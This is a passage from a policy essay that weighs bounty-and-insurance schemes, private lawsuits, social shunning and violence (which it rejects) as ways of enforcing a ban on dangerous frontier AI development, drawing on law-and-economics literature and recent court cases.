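- **Fines:** The official punishment for nearly every crime is a fine, which the insurer pays. Only going without insurance has to carry some other punishment.
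- **Bounties:** Private bounty hunters replace police and prosecutors. A hunter pays for her own investigation and her own lawyers, and collects a bounty if she convinces the court.

Hanson's main complaint about the police is that they protect each other. If an officer beats a suspect, his colleagues may say nothing, and usually nobody else can bring the case. Under Hanson's scheme, any hunter could earn a large sum by exposing the officer, so a cover-up would work only if every hunter who found out stayed silent. Hunters would have to pay for any harm they did, and other hunters could pursue them too.

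The fine and the bounty don't have to be the same amount. The fine gives the insurer and its client a reason to prevent the crime, while the bounty gives hunters a reason to look for it. Hanson's *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing* adds a separate payment to the victim.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose the law sets a $1 million fine for knowingly taking part in a banned training run, and a $250,000 bounty for proving that someone did. A team lead pays $2,000 a year for insurance against the fine, but he must repay the insurer $300,000 if a court convicts him.

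1. The team lead reads the test results, sees that the model is over the limit, and books the computers for another run.
2. The engineer finds the results and the booking on a shared drive. She stops work and copies both. She has never prosecuted anyone, so she sells the copies to a professional hunter for $100,000.
3. The hunter spends $60,000 on lawyers and on an expert who checks how much electricity the computers used. The judge finds the team lead guilty.
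4. The insurer pays the $1 million. The hunter receives $250,000 and has $90,000 left after her costs. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the other $750,000 goes to the treasury.
5. The team lead starts repaying his $300,000. The insurer covers the other $700,000 out of its clients' premiums.
6. When the policy comes up for renewal, the insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that he will do it again. It would lose $35,000 a year on average by covering him, so it asks for $40,000, or $3,000 if he takes a job outside AI.

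Hanson would let an insurer drop a client only at a renewal date that both sides know in advance. Otherwise the insurer could cancel the policy as soon as it heard that somebody had copied the files.

The last step is supposed to provide most of the deterrence. The team lead can keep working in AI, but he has to find $40,000 a year to do so, and no official has to decide whether he is still dangerous.

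### What a premium reveals

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* explains premiums with an example about litter. If dropping a sweet wrapper carries a $1,000 fine, an insurer can afford to cover people for $10 a year only if fewer than 1% of them drop one. If it charges someone $50, it probably thinks her chance of having to pay is closer to 5%. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit:

premium = fine × chance that the client has to pay it

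With a $1 million fine for banned AI work, a programmer who builds websites might have a one in 10,000 chance of being convicted and pay $100 a year for insurance. An engineer whose company has just bought 50,000 chips and won't explain why might have a 2% chance and pay $20,000. The insurer can charge her more on a vague suspicion that a court couldn't act on, which is the cleverest part of the scheme.

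Extinction Bounties argues that people with nothing to hide will share their access logs in return for a discount, and that premiums will then rise for those who refuse, because a growing share of them will have something to hide. This probably works for access logs, which few people mind sharing, but much less well for private emails, because many innocent people would pay a lot to keep a stranger from reading them.

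Premiums are also supposed to guide the hunters. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* says hunters will take notice whenever an insurer drops a client. But an insurer has good reason to hide its suspicions. If hunters learn that it has tripled the engineer's premium, they will investigate her, and the insurer will pay the fine if they find anything. Even if it drops her, it may still owe fines for what she did while it covered her. Insurers would therefore want to keep their prices secret, and legislators would have to force them to publish.

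### Adapting the scheme to AI

Supporters have imagined a single American state fining people as little as $1,000 for trying to advance AI, with the money going to whoever turned them in. Joining a team would then be riskier than working alone, since any colleague could report everybody at once. Extinction Bounties has far larger fines in mind, and departs from Hanson in several other ways:

| | Hanson | Extinction Bounties |
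|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Nearly all | Work on a few technologies that could cause human extinction |
| Insurance | Compulsory for everyone | Possibly voluntary |
| If the offender can't pay | The insurer pays | The insurer pays if there is one; otherwise jail |
| Size of the fine | The harm, adjusted for the chance of detection | Far less than the harm, but repeatable, perhaps daily |
| What the hunter gets | A separate bounty | All of the fine in some examples, part of it in others |
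| Aim | To make people pay for the harm they cause | To make them choose other work |

The narrower scope is a big improvement. Extinction Bounties concedes that Hanson's version is too strong for everyday life, where officials are often right to let people off with a warning. Most people would never notice a scheme that covered only frontier AI and a few kinds of dangerous biology.

But voluntary insurance conflicts with the "guaranteed collection via insurer" promised on the same page, which is meant to stop even rich laboratories and governments from escaping fines through bankruptcy or legal immunity. An insurer can't guarantee the fine of somebody who never bought a policy. And a foreign government that ignores the court's judgment can also ignore its insurer.

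Extinction Bounties' best argument for using bounties on AI is that frontier models take many people to build. *The Goal*, a page on its site, likens the companies that build them to drug cartels, and *The Gist*, another page, argues that any member of a criminal gang can get rich by being the first to betray the others. Suppose each person who could prove a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10% if ten people have proof, 63% if 100 do, and over 99.9% if 1,000 do.

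The scheme depends heavily on how many people have proof. A thousand people may work on the training run, but if only the chief executive, the team lead and a few others have seen the test results, the run could easily stay secret. A bounty does at least give the rest a reason to look for proof.

Public programmes in the United States show that very large rewards can lead insiders to report wrongdoing. Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen, spent seven years documenting payments to doctors and received about $266 million after a $900 million settlement in 2022. But no insurer covered the fines in that kind of programme, so it is evidence only for the bounty part of the scheme.

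### Why high fines attract too many hunters

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, point out that England paid bounties to private enforcers for centuries, had no public prosecutors, and often split fines between the Crown and whoever caught the offender. England gradually abandoned this system during the nineteenth century.

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, revived the idea as a cure for bribery. A salaried inspector gains little by imposing a $1 million fine, so a $50,000 bribe may tempt him. If he could keep the whole fine, he would have no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Becker and Stigler therefore proposed letting private people and firms investigate crimes, prosecute them and keep the fines. A prosecutor who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs.

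William Landes, an economist, and Richard Posner, who later became a judge, replied that this would produce too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $100 of harm. The government could catch every offender and fine each $100, but it is cheaper to catch 10% and fine each $1,000, since offenders still expect to pay $100 on average.

If bounty hunters keep the fines, a $1,000 fine that was meant to save money on enforcement also becomes a $1,000 reward for catching someone, so more people take up hunting. If detection then rises from 10% to 50%, the expected fine rises from $100, which equals the harm, to $500. People will give up activities that were worth $300 to them and did only $100 of damage.

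Cutting the fine helps only partly. Suppose hunters catch a third of offenders when the fine is $300. The expected fine is $100 again, so the deterrence is right. But hunters compete until they spend about $300 to win each $300 fine, or about $10,000 for every 100 offences. This equals the harm done by the offences themselves, so hunting doubles the total cost of crime.

Setting the fine and the bounty separately deals with this well. A government can keep the fine near $1,000 and lower the bounty, say to $200, until hunters catch only 10% of offenders. Hunters then spend about $20 per offence. Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* adds that offenders should pay for the hunting too, so the fine becomes ($100 + $20) ÷ 10%, or $1,200. If the government doesn't know which bounty produces 10% detection, it can adjust the amount over time.

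If a ban on AI development is justified, hardly any violations are worth allowing, so catching half of them is better than catching a tenth. Overenforcement becomes a danger when the rules cover too much. Landes and Posner note that police ignore trivial traffic offences and that inspectors overlook building rules that would stop all building if strictly enforced. A regulator could likewise ignore a safety researcher whose experiment ran an hour over the limit, but a bounty hunter would take her to court because the bounty is the same as for any other violation.

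Landes and Posner compared bounty hunters with an ideal government, not with real ones, which are often lazy or short of money. They didn't claim to have shown that hunters are worse than real police forces.

### Why enormous harms attract too few

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found the opposite problem for very harmful offences. Bounty hunters earn their income from fines, so if they deter almost everybody, they earn almost nothing.

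Suppose 100 companies could train a banned model, none of them can pay more than $50 million, and it costs bounty hunters $200 million a year to watch them all properly. In the first year 20 companies break the ban, and the hunters collect $1 billion. The fines scare the others, and the next year only one company breaks the ban. The hunters collect $50 million, lose $150 million, and start to close down. They can cover their costs only if about four companies break the ban every year.

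Four offences a year may be tolerable for double parking, but not for something that might kill everyone. A government would gladly spend $200 million on inspections and catch nobody. This seems to me a more serious problem for extinction bounties than overenforcement, because bounties work worst against the offences their supporters most want to prevent.

Polinsky shows that paying bounty hunters something other than the fine can produce the best result, if hunters compete and are cheaper than officials. But paying them more than the fine could perversely make it profitable to train the dangerous models a ban is meant to prevent. If the bounty were $100 million and the fine $50 million, a hunter could secretly pay a company to break the ban, collect the bounty, refund the company's fine, and split the remaining $50 million with it. Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*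 calls this collusion and recommends keeping rewards no higher than fines.

A better solution is to pay inspectors to keep watch, whether or not they find anything. Bounties could then supplement their work.

### Hush money

When the bounty is smaller than the fine, the hunter and the offender both have a reason to stay out of court. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a hunter who discovers that a laboratory is secretly training a dangerous model. The fine is $50 million and her bounty would be $10 million, but the laboratory offers her $15 million to keep quiet. If she accepts, she gets $5 million more than the bounty, the laboratory saves $35 million, and the training run continues.

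Hanson calls this bounty hunter blackmail and sees several obstacles to it:

- Another hunter may have the same evidence, or may buy it from this one.
- The hunter may be bluffing, and may be recording the conversation to get a confession.
- She can always come back and ask for more.

Garoupa and Klerman reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. If many hunters know about an offence, bribing one of them is pointless because the next will want a bribe too. If only one knows, bribery will be common. In this example each hunter wants more than $10 million, so the laboratory can bribe four people for less than the fine, but bribing five would cost more than the fine.

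Bounties would probably work better against a project where hundreds of people have seen the evidence than against one run by a small, close group.

The insurer may well be the one offering the bribe, since it pays the fine. Hanson thinks that if the fine is more than about three times the bounty (in the example it is five times), the law has to ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. But then a hunter who learned that a company was about to start a banned run could not warn its insurer, who might have stopped it. She would do better to wait for the crime and collect the bounty. Hanson reluctantly accepts this loss and hopes that insurers will spot most crimes in advance by themselves.

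For burglary that may be a fair trade, but if the crime could end in extinction, preventing it is worth far more than punishing it. Hunters should be able to earn a reward by taking a warning to a public official. Setting the bounty close to the fine would also help. With a $45 million bounty, the two sides would have only $5 million to share. A bounty that high would attract too many hunters, but that is the smaller problem for this kind of offence.

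### Collecting the bounty on yourself

Landes and Posner describe how an offender could also escape punishment by turning himself in and collecting the bounty. A thief who steals $10 at a time and has a 1% chance of facing a $1,000 fine should expect to lose $10 per theft. But if he can turn himself in whenever a hunter gets close, he gets the $1,000 fine back as the bounty. He only has to return the last $10 he took, which works out at 10 cents per theft on average.

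They regard this as an abuse. *The Gist* calls it "a feature" because it breaks up gangs. In its story, a small-time drug dealer reports himself, his two runners, his supplier and his customers. The bounties total $1.7 million, and he keeps $800,000 and retires.

Paying bounties to offenders who report themselves helps break up groups of offenders, and it might well persuade an engineer to come forward. But a chief executive could finish the banned run, sell the model, and then report himself and his entire staff for a thousand bounties. Insurance makes this worse, because his insurer would pay his fine and he would collect it as a bounty. The insurer could refuse to cover clients who report themselves, but he could have a friend file the report for him.

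Hanson has a better rule for people who confess. An offender who turns himself in quickly pays a reduced fine, and nobody gets a bounty. This gives him a reason to confess early without letting him profit from it.

### False accusations and entrapment

Extinction Bounties predicts few baseless accusations because hunters are paid only if they win. Landes and Posner add that proving a true claim usually costs less than proving a false one, so framing people would be a poor investment. Becker and Stigler's rule about legal costs would make it even less profitable.

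Those replies work well against invented crimes but less well against honest mistakes. If 2% of convictions are wrong, increasing the number of convictions from 10 to 50 raises the average number of innocent people convicted from 0.2 to 1. Hanson would keep courts sceptical to guard against hunters who make up evidence. But he has also suggested that competition among hunters might allow us to drop juries and accept weaker proof, because we would have less reason to fear that prosecutors were colluding with judges. These two proposals can't safely be combined. An engineer who faces a $1 million fine, and perhaps jail if she has no insurance, should have at least the protection that a shoplifter has now.

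Insurance helps the accused in one respect. Defendants often plead guilty because they can't afford a trial, but an insurer with a million dollars at stake can afford excellent lawyers. If a trial would cost more than the fine, though, the insurer would rather pay the fine, even if that leaves the accused with a conviction. Her policy should require the insurer to get her consent first.

Hunters might also cause the crimes they report. In the 1750s a London gang led by Stephen MacDaniel lured young men into committing robberies and collected the rewards for their convictions. It also framed Joshua Kidden, who was hanged. A modern hunter could pose as an investor and offer a struggling laboratory $20 million to train a model over the limit.

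Courts already acquit people entrapped by the police, and they could also acquit people entrapped by bounty hunters. A hunter who set up the laboratory would then waste her $20 million. Landes and Posner also point out that police officers entrap people too, which is why the defence exists. But an officer's salary, unlike a hunter's bounty, doesn't depend on someone committing a crime.

Waiting is harder to prevent than entrapment, because a hunter who waits hasn't done anything. Landes and Posner reply that somebody else may get to the offender first, but this again assumes that several people know about the offense. Hanson would also let the bounty rise with the time since the crime, so that hard cases eventually become worth solving. While a training run is still going on, a rising bounty would reward hunters for waiting. It would be safer to pay the full bounty for proof that somebody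 is *preparing* a banned run, and to let it rise only once the run is over.

### Colleagues who can't trust each other

Extinction Bounties includes a section, "No One to Trust", on whether an AI developer could rely on his intern or his boss when either might be collecting evidence against him. The proposal is meant to create this distrust, which supporters expect to make secrecy so hard to maintain that companies will choose to be open.

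Bounties would probably deter a laboratory that is trying to break the law. It would be good if the team lead didn't book the computers for fear that an engineer would report the project. But bounties would also harm a laboratory whose work is legal but close to the limit, because anyone who hears a researcher describe a borderline experiment can wonder whether reporting it would earn them a million dollars.

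Advance rulings from the regulator would limit the damage, as long as hunters can't challenge an approved experiment. The vaguely defined offence that Extinction Bounties recommends would make the distrust much worse.

### Insurers that refuse, and insurers that pay

Supporters aren't worried that insurers will refuse to cover dangerous laboratories, because this would stop people from working there. In one of the site's stories, a farming company goes bankrupt after insurers decline to cover its new staff on reasonable terms.

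The story also shows how an insurer might withhold evidence from the authorities. The underwriter has photographs suggesting that the company has botched its safety work, and he shows them to one applicant. He never reports them because he isn't certain they would secure a conviction and would rather avoid the fight. After the company fails, the insurer reportedly sells the evidence back to its founder at a profit. This is fiction, but it comes from people who like the scheme, and the insurer behaves as its incentives suggest. If the company had been training a dangerous model, the underwriter's silence could have been disastrous. Legislators should require insurers to report serious evidence of a violation.

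An insurer's refusal could also close a harmless laboratory. The insurer has little to gain from one small client and a lot to lose, so it may turn away anyone whose work it doesn't understand. Hanson suggests a public insurer open to everyone, which would at least give rejected researchers another way to get coverage.

The opposite worry is that insurance keeps the fine from deterring people. One of Hanson's readers predicts that people will treat their premiums as a cost of doing illegal business. If the team lead's policy paid the whole fine and his premium never changed, breaking the ban would cost him nothing. For roughly this reason, Britain's financial regulators forbid firms to insure against the regulators' fines.

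Hanson replies that the insurer and the client together still bear the full fine, so they will find some way to prevent the offence. The insurer can raise the premium, make the client pay part of the fine, monitor him, or write a harsher punishment into his contract. This is a good answer if the insurer can tell who is risky. If it can't, it will charge careful and reckless clients the same price. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that when American states made car insurance compulsory, and more drivers bought it as a result, more people died on the roads. Car insurers know a lot about drivers and charge bad ones more, but this apparently didn't prevent the extra deaths.

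### Do insurers regulate well?

Extinction Bounties takes its main evidence from aviation. It cites a 1968 paper by G. I. Whitehead Jr. on the role of insurance companies in air safety, and gives insurers part of the credit for better engines, weather radar, flight recorders and autopilots. Insurers refuse airlines that neglect maintenance or training. But governments also license airlines, inspect them and investigate every serious crash, and Australia made cockpit recorders compulsory after a crash in Queensland in 1960. Flying became very safe under both insurance and regulation, so we can't tell from its safety record how much the insurers contributed.

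Anaesthesia is a better example. In the 1980s American anaesthetists went through insurers' files on malpractice claims and found that many patients had been injured because nobody noticed they weren't getting enough oxygen. Better monitoring became standard, and anaesthesia became much safer. The insurers helped mainly by having a large collection of records of what had gone wrong.

The closest comparison for AI executives is the insurance many companies buy to cover shareholder lawsuits against their directors and officers. The legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout that business for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies or make them behave better. Executives didn't want an insurer telling them how to run the firm, and an insurer that insisted could lose the client to a competitor.

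Insurers of frontier AI would have few records to learn from and very large losses to cover. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that no plausible policy could pay for a disaster that killed a million people. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) agrees that traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

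A fine-insured bounty avoids part of this problem because the insurer covers the fine, not the disaster. An insurer could easily cover a $1 million fine, though not the $82 billion fine calculated for a one in a million chance of extinction. It also has to predict only whether a client will break a rule, not whether a model will kill anyone. If the rule limits computing, the insurer can check the client's electricity bills.

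Daily fines could still ruin an insurer. If a court ruled a common training method illegal, every client who had used it would start to owe $1 million a day at the same time. The American insurer AIG misjudged a similar risk and needed a government rescue in 2008, after promising to cover losses on mortgage investments that fell in value together.

Nobody has tried the whole scheme. Extinction Bounties calls it "still a radical idea", says that parts of it already exist, and recommends pilots. Illegal waste dumping would be a sensible first test, since it is common enough to measure and a wrong verdict wouldn't ruin anybody. A city could require waste haulers to carry insurance, pay bounties for proof of dumping, and see within a few years whether insurers identified the bad haulers before the bounty hunters did.

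## Who may enforce: the state, private parties, or both

Even if bounty hunters caught every banned training run, it might still be wrong to let them do it. A prosecutor who charges the chief executive acts for the public and can lose her job for doing it badly, while a bounty hunter acts for herself. Other arrangements lie between these two, and some are more private than either:

| Enforcer | Who can call it off | Who gets the money | Proof needed |
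|---|---|---|---|
| Public prosecutor | The prosecutor or her superiors | The treasury | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Private person suing in the government's name | The plaintiff or the government, with a court's approval | The treasury, with up to 30% for the plaintiff | More likely than not |
| Citizen suing under environmental law | The plaintiff | The treasury; the plaintiff recovers only legal costs | More likely than not |
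| Stranger suing for a fixed sum | The plaintiff | The plaintiff | More likely than not |
| People who boycott or shun | Each of them separately | Nobody | None |

### Officials only

In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the United States attorney general, said that a prosecutor has more control over life, liberty and reputation than anyone else in America. A prosecutor can decide whether to charge the lead of an AI team, and how serious the charge should be. In return, she has legal duties that private people don't have, such as handing over evidence that helps the defence.

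If the prosecutor does nothing, the chief executive goes unpunished. The prosecutor might also charge a laboratory whose owner had criticised the president and ignore a more dangerous one whose owner had praised him.

Both main American state laws on frontier AI rely on officials for enforcement. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Members of the public may report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

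SB 53 lets covered safety staff sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger, and they can win damages and legal fees, as National Law Review notes. An employee who is fired must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

New York's RAISE Act lets the attorney general sue for penalties but gives private parties no right to sue over violations (New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). A state office can also penalise developers, after a hearing, for not filing a required disclosure (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Someone injured by a model could presumably still sue for negligence, since the act only declines to create a new right to sue.

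Neither law would let the engineer sue the company over the training run itself. She could only report it to an official, who might not act.

### Suing in the government's name

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors had cheated the Union army. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf, in what lawyers call a *qui tam* suit. Suppose the company sells a model to the Pentagon and falsely certifies that the model has passed its safety tests. The engineer could bring a case like this:

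1. She files her suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate.
2. The government either takes over the case or leaves her to run it.
3. If the company loses, it pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty. She gets 15% to 25% of the money if the government took over and 25% to 30% if it didn't.
4. The government can also step in later and ask the court to dismiss the case, even if she objects. Courts almost always agree.

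Private people brought 15,246 of the 21,480 suits filed under the act between 1986 and 2022, or 71%, according to Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments*. They filed a record of nearly 1,300 suits in fiscal year 2025.

Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows these suits. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several other companies, alleging that they had submitted false diagnoses to get more money from Medicare. A federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, threw out the case in 2024. The Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint federal officers. Mizelle thought someone who decides whom to sue for the government is such an officer, and that Zafirov had "appointed herself", as National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality* (2025) reports.

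An appeals court revived the case on 1 September 2026. Writing for the court in *United States v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, Branch (2026) reasons that an officer must hold a continuing position. Zafirov's role lasted for one case, paid her only if she won, and couldn't pass to a successor. According to Chenery (2026), in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered*, every other appeals court to consider the question has reached the same result.

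Mizelle's court must now consider the defendants' two remaining arguments: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that he can't supervise private plaintiffs closely enough. At least three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about these suits, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026), so an AI ban that relied on such suits could lose its enforcers.

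The September ruling also gives some reason for doubt about private enforcers. Branch notes that a plaintiff like Zafirov works only when she has a case, and that the only penalty she faces for refusing to act is losing her fee. This helps to show that she isn't an officer, but it also means the public can't depend on her as it does on a safety inspector.

In November 2026 another appeals court decided a case brought by Brook Jackson, who had worked for about two weeks at a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She complained that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and the company fired her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. When she sued in the government's name, the government first left her to run the case but later asked the court to dismiss it, saying the suit had little merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden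 its agencies. The court agreed. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.* (Willett, 2026), the appeals court wrote that claims like hers "remain the Government's to control".

Government control over private suits makes them easier to justify, because an official who answers to the public can stop a foolish or cruel one. But it means these suits can't do much when officials don't want to enforce the law. If a president disliked a ban on AI models, his Justice Department could ask a court to dismiss an engineer's suit to enforce it. Private suits help when the authorities are willing to enforce the law but lack information or lawyers.

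Private people can't bring federal criminal charges on their own, so this kind of suit could cost the chief executive money but couldn't send him to prison.

### Citizen suits

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, people who use a river can sue a factory that pollutes it illegally. They must first give the factory and the authorities 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the authorities are already diligently prosecuting the factory. Any penalty goes to the treasury. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, says an environmental group can recover only its legal fees, though suing can show its members that it is doing important work.

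The citizen suit seems to me the best model for AI if officials are lazy or too close to the industry. To stop one, the government has to prosecute the case itself; it can't just ask a court to drop the suit because it dislikes the policy. And a group that recovers only its costs has little reason to bring trivial cases.

The main obstacle to private enforcement is that federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered or face a concrete injury. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a group sue over mercury in a South Carolina river because its members had stopped fishing and swimming there. A woman who lives near a data centre can't show a comparable injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 6,332 people had credit files that wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists, but the company hadn't sent the files to anyone. The Court said the risk of harm alone didn't entitle them to damages.

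The Court left room for an order to prevent imminent and substantial harm. A plaintiff might get such an order against a training run, but would have to persuade a judge that the danger met that standard, and experts disagree widely about the danger. State courts are sometimes less strict. The notice period would also need to be much shorter, since a company could finish a small training run in 60 days.

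Rewarding people who bring citizen suits makes the suits more common and less sensible. Since 1986, California's Proposition 65 has let private people sue businesses that don't warn customers about certain chemicals, and keep a quarter of the penalty. One group sued Starbucks and other sellers over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when coffee beans are roasted. In 2018 a judge ruled that the sellers had to warn customers that coffee might cause cancer, and the next year the state had to adopt a rule exempting coffee. Under a similar AI law, people might sue small companies over minor omissions, such as a page missing from a safety report.

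### Strangers who sue for a fixed sum

In 2021 Texas passed SB 8, which allowed almost anyone to sue a person who performed an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy or helped someone get one. The plaintiff didn't need any connection to the patient. Plaintiffs who won would get at least $10,000 for each abortion, plus their legal costs. Defendants couldn't recover their legal costs even if they won.

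The Texas law barred state officials from enforcing it, so that abortion clinics would have nobody to sue beforehand. The Supreme Court largely accepted this in December 2021. The number of abortions in the state fell by about 60% in the law's first month, even though people had brought hardly any suits. A San Antonio doctor, Alan Braid, deliberately provoked a test case by announcing in a newspaper that he had broken the law. Two former lawyers from other states sued him. A judge dismissed one of the suits the next year because the plaintiff hadn't been injured.

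A legislature that wanted to scare people away from AI might find it very attractive to let anyone sue those who helped with a banned training run and collect $10,000 from each. "Helped" might include electricians and canteen cooks, who could each face several suits in different towns and have to pay for a lawyer in every one. No official could choose to spare them. Because the law would frighten people mostly through the expense of defending themselves, it would deter the innocent as well as the guilty.

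This method of private enforcement can serve any cause. In 2022 California copied it to let private people sue sellers of certain illegal guns. A state that wanted to win the AI race could let people sue anyone who obstructed that effort, including safety campaigners.

### Who has the right to punish?

John Locke gave the best-known argument that private people may punish wrongdoers. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he imagined people living without a government. The moral law against murder would be useless if nobody could punish murderers, so Locke concluded that everybody has the right to punish them. In his view, the state gets its right to punish from its citizens, who hand theirs over.

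Locke's view of punishment supports bounty hunters less than it first seems to. He thought people judge badly in their own cases, because they excuse their friends and punish their enemies too harshly, and that they set up governments to escape this problem. Someone who lives under a working government has therefore given up the right to punish, and a bounty hunter can regain it only from the legislature. Extinction Bounties appears to accept this, since its disclaimer says that its ideas would need "statutory authority" and aren't invitations to private policing.

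Two practical arguments for private enforcement are stronger than Locke's. Officials may protect an industry that funds their campaigns or might later hire them, and insiders know things that no official does. But neither requires letting strangers run prosecutions. A government can pay insiders for information and still let a prosecutor decide how to use it. It can also empower several public enforcers who answer to different voters, as the Hawley–Murphy bill does, so the industry would have to win over many offices instead of one.

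The legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel object to private enforcement even when it works well. In "The Case Against Privatization" (2013), which is mainly about private prisons and mercenaries, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Punishment is the public's condemnation of a wrong. If a stranger locks the chief executive in a cellar for ten years, he suffers as much as he would in prison, but nobody has punished him on the public's behalf.
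2. To act on the public's behalf, people must defer to its decisions rather than their own opinions about what would be good for it.
3. This takes an ongoing practice in which elected politicians can guide and correct the people who carry out their decisions.
4. Private contractors stand outside that practice, so they can't punish in the public's name, however well they behave.

This argument seems too strong, because it would be odd to say that none of the thieves caught by England's private enforcers were really punished. A judge sentenced them on the public's behalf, whoever had brought them to court. The argument is strongest against Hanson's proposal to let insurers and their clients choose punishments such as torture or exile. It is weaker against a bounty hunter who only gives evidence to a court, and weakest against a private suit that the government can stop.

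Another worry is that private enforcers have no reason to be merciful or even careful. Between 1999 and 2015, Britain's Post Office privately prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches, because its computer system showed money missing. The system was faulty, and many of them were innocent. The Post Office was owned by the government, but it was also the supposed victim and had a strong interest in believing its own computers. Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024.

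Official prosecutors also ruin innocent people. Some care a great deal about their conviction rate, and what they present as mercy can be favouritism. But an independent prosecutor would have had less to lose by admitting that the computers were wrong. The bounty hunter who accuses the engineer may have spent $60,000 on the case, and she won't recover that money if she drops it because she decides the engineer meant well.

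People also fear that bounties will turn neighbours into informers. After SB 8 passed, Uber and Lyft promised to pay the legal costs of any driver sued for taking a passenger to an abortion clinic. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) found that in areas of East Germany where the secret police had more informers, people still trusted each other less many years after the regime fell.

Supporters can reply that a rule about frontier AI would affect a few thousand people, and that East German informers reported jokes and opinions, not dangerous projects. This reply is mostly right, but only if the offence is defined narrowly. A rule against "advancing AI" would give landlords a reason to read their tenants' mail.

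### Shunning people who work at AI companies

People can penalize an AI engineer without any law, for example by no longer inviting them to dinner. In *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (2020), the philosopher Linda Radzik discusses how ordinary people enforce morality, such as by telling each other off, boycotting shops and shaming people online. She thinks the proper aim of such punishment is to press wrongdoers to make amends. Whether it is permissible depends on what the wrongdoers deserve, what good it would do, and whether the people punishing them have the authority to do so.

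Private enforcement is easy to justify when an AI company's chief executive lies about something that could kill his friends. They could reasonably refuse to see him until he tells the regulator the truth. A farmer in Peru who has never met him also has the authority to condemn him, because the farmer's life is at risk too.

The engineer's case is harder. If she works at a company that obeys the law and sincerely believes her work makes AI safer, it isn't clear that she has done anything wrong. A friend who disagrees should argue with her. Shunning her would punish her for her position on an unsettled question, and she would probably make new friends at work who never question what she does.

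Refusing to hire former AI staff is even worse. If the aim is to get people to leave dangerous jobs, they need somewhere to go. Universities and charities should welcome them, though they might fairly turn down a chief executive who lied.

Also, nobody keeps track of how much social punishment a person receives in total. One rude message is a mild penalty, but a developer who gets 50,000 of them may be afraid to leave the house, even though each sender has done little. No judge can tell people to stop, and the punishment has no set end, as a prison sentence does. John Stuart Mill thought that this kind of pressure could be worse than the law because it "leaves fewer means of escape".

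It is fair to shun someone over her work in AI only if she knowingly took part in something clearly wrong, the people shunning her have checked the facts, and they would stop if she put it right. Simply working at an AI company doesn't meet that standard. Boycotting the company is much easier to justify, because customers have no obligation to buy from it.

### Violence and threats

None of these arguments justifies attacking or threatening people who work on AI, even for someone convinced that extinction is near and that the government will do nothing about it.

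Self-defence doesn't justify a private attack on an engineer who develops high-risk AI. It covers force against someone who is about to hurt somebody, when there is no other way to stop them. An engineer who is fixing code isn't about to hurt anyone. Any harm depends on many later decisions by other people, and violence against her wouldn't stop the project. She also hasn't had a trial. Her attacker would be accusing, judging and punishing her himself, which Locke thought governments were meant to prevent.

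An attacker cannot justify killing one person by pointing to a tiny chance of saving eight billion, because the attack could also make things worse. It could push AI companies' work into secrecy, discredit everybody who wants legal limits and lead governments to shield the companies from scrutiny. The attacker has no way of knowing that his chance of helping is larger than his chance of doing harm. If sincere belief were enough to justify an attack, someone who thought that AI would soon cure cancer could attack the people campaigning for a ban.

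Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, believed that modern technology was destroying human freedom. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, but technology kept developing as before. The dead were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist who opened a parcel addressed to someone else.

Threats are wrong for the same reasons. They make the engineer and her family live in fear over something no court has found her guilty of, and they would make AI companies more secretive at a time when outsiders most need to know what is going on.

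When a government fails to act, people can still publish evidence, strike, sue, vote and protest. They can even break minor laws openly and without violence, and accept arrest. The chance that these methods will fail does not make violence a better option.

### Fining foreign researchers

A ban in one country doesn't bind a laboratory in another. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* prefers a treaty or, failing that, a coalition of countries such as the United States, Japan and Canada. But it also suggests that a single superpower could fine foreigners "regardless of where the actual offense took place" and pay the money to whoever reported them. Other supporters have gone further and imagined an American state, such as Arkansas, that pays bounties, with people luring researchers there on a winter holiday so that they could be fined.

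Arkansas couldn't lawfully do this to someone whose work was legal at home in Massachusetts. In its 2003 decision limiting punitive damages, the Supreme Court said that a state can't punish a defendant for conduct that was lawful where it occurred.

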